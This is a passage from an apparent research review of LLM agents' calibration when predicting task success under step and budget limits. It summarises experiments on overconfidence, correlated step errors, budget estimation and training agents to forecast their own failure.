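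Liang and colleagues trained their own agent with different turn limits, told it the limit, and made it answer from what it had found when its turns ran out. It was right 39.0% of the time with 4 turns and 48.1% with 32. An agent's confidence under a short limit should therefore depend partly on whether it will stop in time to answer, as well as on how much it can find out.

Neither group asked its agents how confident they were. A search of preprints found no experiment that tells agents different limits and compares their stated confidence. Such an experiment would give an agent the same tasks with limits of, say, 20 and 60 steps, and ask it before the first step and at regular intervals how likely it is to succeed within the limit. Repeating the experiment with hidden limits would separate the effect of knowing the limit from the effect of having fewer steps.

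### Forecasts before, during and after the work

The existing studies of agents' confidence keep the step limit fixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro test. A separate agent running the same model forecast whether each attempt would succeed. It could read the files but not run or change any code. Before the attempt, it had only the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it also had the work so far, and afterwards it had the finished change.

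| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

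Gemini's forecasts after the work averaged 77%, although it had solved only 22% of the tasks. In all three models, forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work, citing doubt that the model would find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the finished code, which was wrong, it gave 82%.

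The fall in confidence during the work differs from the fall in the step-limit model. The checkpoints were fractions of each attempt's own length, so all 100 attempts were still running at every checkpoint. An accurate forecaster's average should therefore have stayed at 35%, 22% and 27% throughout. Claude's average went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low.

The drops in confidence also did not show which attempts were failing. At each checkpoint, average confidence was almost the same for attempts that would succeed as for those that would fail. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures.

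Kaddour and colleagues did not vary the step limit, so their results can't show whether the models would have taken a tighter one into account. Their checkpoints depend on a total length that no one knows in advance, as do the cuts that Yoon and colleagues made in reasoning traces.

Asking after each action avoids that problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did this on 499 easier software tasks, with a limit of 70 tool calls. The agent doing the work gave the probability that it would succeed before using up its calls, which is the probability in the step-limit model. But the limit was high enough that agents rarely reached it.

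All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped separate successes from failures. It then rose slowly on the other tasks too, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start.

Claude's confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, but the difference in what they asked may matter more. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. If the prompt caused the doubt, we would expect doubt about both good and bad attempts, which is what the study found.

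Newer models are still overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks. Mean confidence exceeded the success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell two or three points more. If models adjust as little for a shorter step limit as they do for harder tasks, they will be most overconfident when the limit is tight.

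### Fifty steps in a simulated house

The closest match to the step-limit model is in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026). They ran Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. The agent had 50 steps, and at each step it stated its confidence that it would eventually succeed. It succeeded in 51% of 512 runs, and 68% of the runs reached step 20.

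The model fits these runs well. If 59% of tasks are solvable and each step has a 4.1% chance of finishing a solvable one, the model reproduces both percentages. It also predicts an average run of 33 steps, close to the measured 33.5. Under this fit, an unfinished run's chance of success averages about 46% over the first ten steps and about 4% over the last ten.

The agent's confidence was 12 points below the success rate of the remaining runs during the first ten steps and 42 points above it during the last ten. Combined with the fitted chances, these gaps imply that mean confidence rose from roughly 34% to 46% while the real chance of finishing fell almost to zero.

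A simple formula that used only the number of steps taken separated successful runs from failed ones far better than the agent's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.533, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula reached 0.768 and stated confidence only 0.293, which means that the model tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed.

The advantage of counting steps depends on the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions that require combining facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps. Its runs averaged 2.7 steps and varied little in length, so the step count ranked them only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.495). Stated confidence ranked the runs better, but it was too high at every step, by about 25 points early on.

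### From steps to the whole task

An agent could instead state its confidence in each action, and software could multiply these numbers to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues give an example of why this can fail even if the agent is perfectly calibrated at every step. A task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent is 50% confident in each. Multiplying gives an estimate of 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need the same coin to land heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

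For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only when $\rho$ is zero. Agents' steps tend to be positively correlated, because a mistake affects later steps. On ALFWorld, Lin, Lan and colleagues counted a step as right if it did not move the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them were right, but all 20 were right 62% of the time. The correct method is to multiply each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

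Agents' overconfidence about whole tasks can come from overconfidence in single steps, but not from positive correlation between steps, which makes the simple product of the step probabilities too low. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in each of four independent steps, but each is right only 85% of the time. Multiplying its confidences gives 81% for the whole task, but all four steps would be right only 52% of the time, so a 10-point gap at each step becomes a 29-point gap over the task.

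One experiment used chains of four separate questions and multiplied the model's confidence in each answer to get its confidence in the whole chain. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence on single questions contributed about ten times as much error as the link did.

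An agent's confidence in its individual steps can also be too low while its confidence in finishing the task is too high. During the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was 31 points underconfident about its steps and 42 points overconfident about finishing. A correction fitted to one kind of confidence would make the other worse.

Multiplying step probabilities also treats every mistake as fatal, although agents can often undo one. They may still run out of steps. In the Qwen runs that contained a mistake, the first came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, measured by the number of steps still needed, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on recovery, though they did not test whether a larger limit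 would have let more runs succeed.

### Estimating the budget still needed

An agent needs some idea of how much work is left to judge whether it will finish in time. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five models on four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They first recorded each agent working without a budget constraint. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

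In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. Their ranges also often missed the true figure. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success at the tasks was only weakly related to the quality of the estimates.

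Such optimism causes a larger error under a tight limit. If the agent in the step-limit model believed that each step had a 10% chance of finishing a solvable task, rather than 5%, it would state 60% instead of the correct 57% under a limit of 60 steps, and 53% instead of 38% under a limit of 20.

The models also predicted failure late. On runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Although the models rarely declared a task impossible, stopping a run the first time they did would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

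Lin, Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better estimates for the puzzles. Its accuracy in judging whether a puzzle was feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But a forecaster can be very accurate about a weak agent by always predicting failure. The much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of the puzzles, so "impossible" would have been right for 93% of its runs.

Precise estimates were harder to learn. After further training, the small model's ranges contained the true budget 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Models trained on one kind of task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of the score that training had given them.

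Each task in these experiments had a single fixed cap, so the results don't show whether the models would have declared more tasks impossible under a smaller cap.

### Correcting an agent's confidence

The simplest way to make agents less overconfident is to ask them to look for mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the reviewing agent to search for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave an incorrect one-line change that looked sensible an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

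For GPT, though, the prompt lowered forecasts by about the same amount on successful attempts (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these models found some real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither model's difference was statistically clear. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

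A fitted correction worked better for GPT. Platt scaling of its ordinary reviews lowered ECE to 0.01, but these reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected forecasts must have been close to GPT's 35% success rate for most tasks. A constant forecast of 35% has a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than the 0.31 to 0.40 that GPT's actual forecasts scored before and after the work. Constant forecasts at the success rate also score better than Claude's and Gemini's actual forecasts. However, a constant forecast would not help in deciding which attempts to check.

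Corrections to an agent's confidence also need to depend on the step. On the questions that combine facts from several articles, a Qwen model tested by Lin, Lan and colleagues was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. Using one correction curve for all steps reduced ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at the late steps almost unchanged.

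The step limit also matters, just as the thinking budget does for single questions. In the step-limit model, an agent that has used 20 steps without success should be 30% confident if its limit is 60 and 14% if its limit is 30. An evaluator would therefore need to fit the correction to both the steps used and those remaining.

Even badly calibrated confidence can guide decisions if it ranks answers well. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked web-searching agents for their confidence after long searches. When DeepSeek-V3.1 stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, it was right only 53% of the time, perhaps partly because it was prompted to assume that every question had an answer. But answers with a stated confidence below 70% were almost never right.

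Ou and colleagues had the agent start again when its confidence fell below a threshold, up to ten times. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, using 3.76 attempts on average. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. The final answer's confidence still needs correcting, because each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the threshold, as repeated checks do in early exit.

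Failing can make agents more careful without making their stated confidence accurate. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, where each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the offers, and its profits rose, but its stated chance of success fell only a little. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made almost nothing. Every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50%.

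### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete the task. The training used ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. The reward for each step included

$$1-(p-Y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the confidence stated at that step and $Y$ is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. As in the method of Damani and colleagues, the best number to state is the true probability, but here it is the probability of finishing the task, not of a single answer being right. Four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the success rate, which stayed near 20%.

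Much of this improvement came from learning that most steps belong to failed attempts, because successful attempts end early while failed ones tend to run to the limit. In the step-limit model with 60 steps, 57% of attempts succeed but contain only 28% of the steps. In Hathidara's experiment, 20% of attempts succeeded and contained 5.7% of the steps. Mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

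Discrimination can mislead for the same reason. Confidence that fell with every step would separate successes from failures quite well over a whole run, even if it reflected no insight into the task. Hathidara therefore looked separately at the first three steps, where counting steps is no better than chance, and compared confidence in several ways.

| Comparison over the first three steps | What it can measure | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
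|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from any successful and any failed attempt | Recognising hard tasks and failing attempts | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Recognising hard tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Recognising failing attempts | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The agent became better at recognising hard tasks, and recognised them sooner. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, AUROC over all attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent did not clearly improve at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Hathidara compared such attempts at the same step over the whole run, which removes the effects of difficulty and step count, and found that none of the four rewards made a detectable difference.

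The trained confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give the agent than for deciding when to stop an attempt. Training may be able to make it useful for both. In TextWorld, another text game, the agent got better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared when measured over whole runs.
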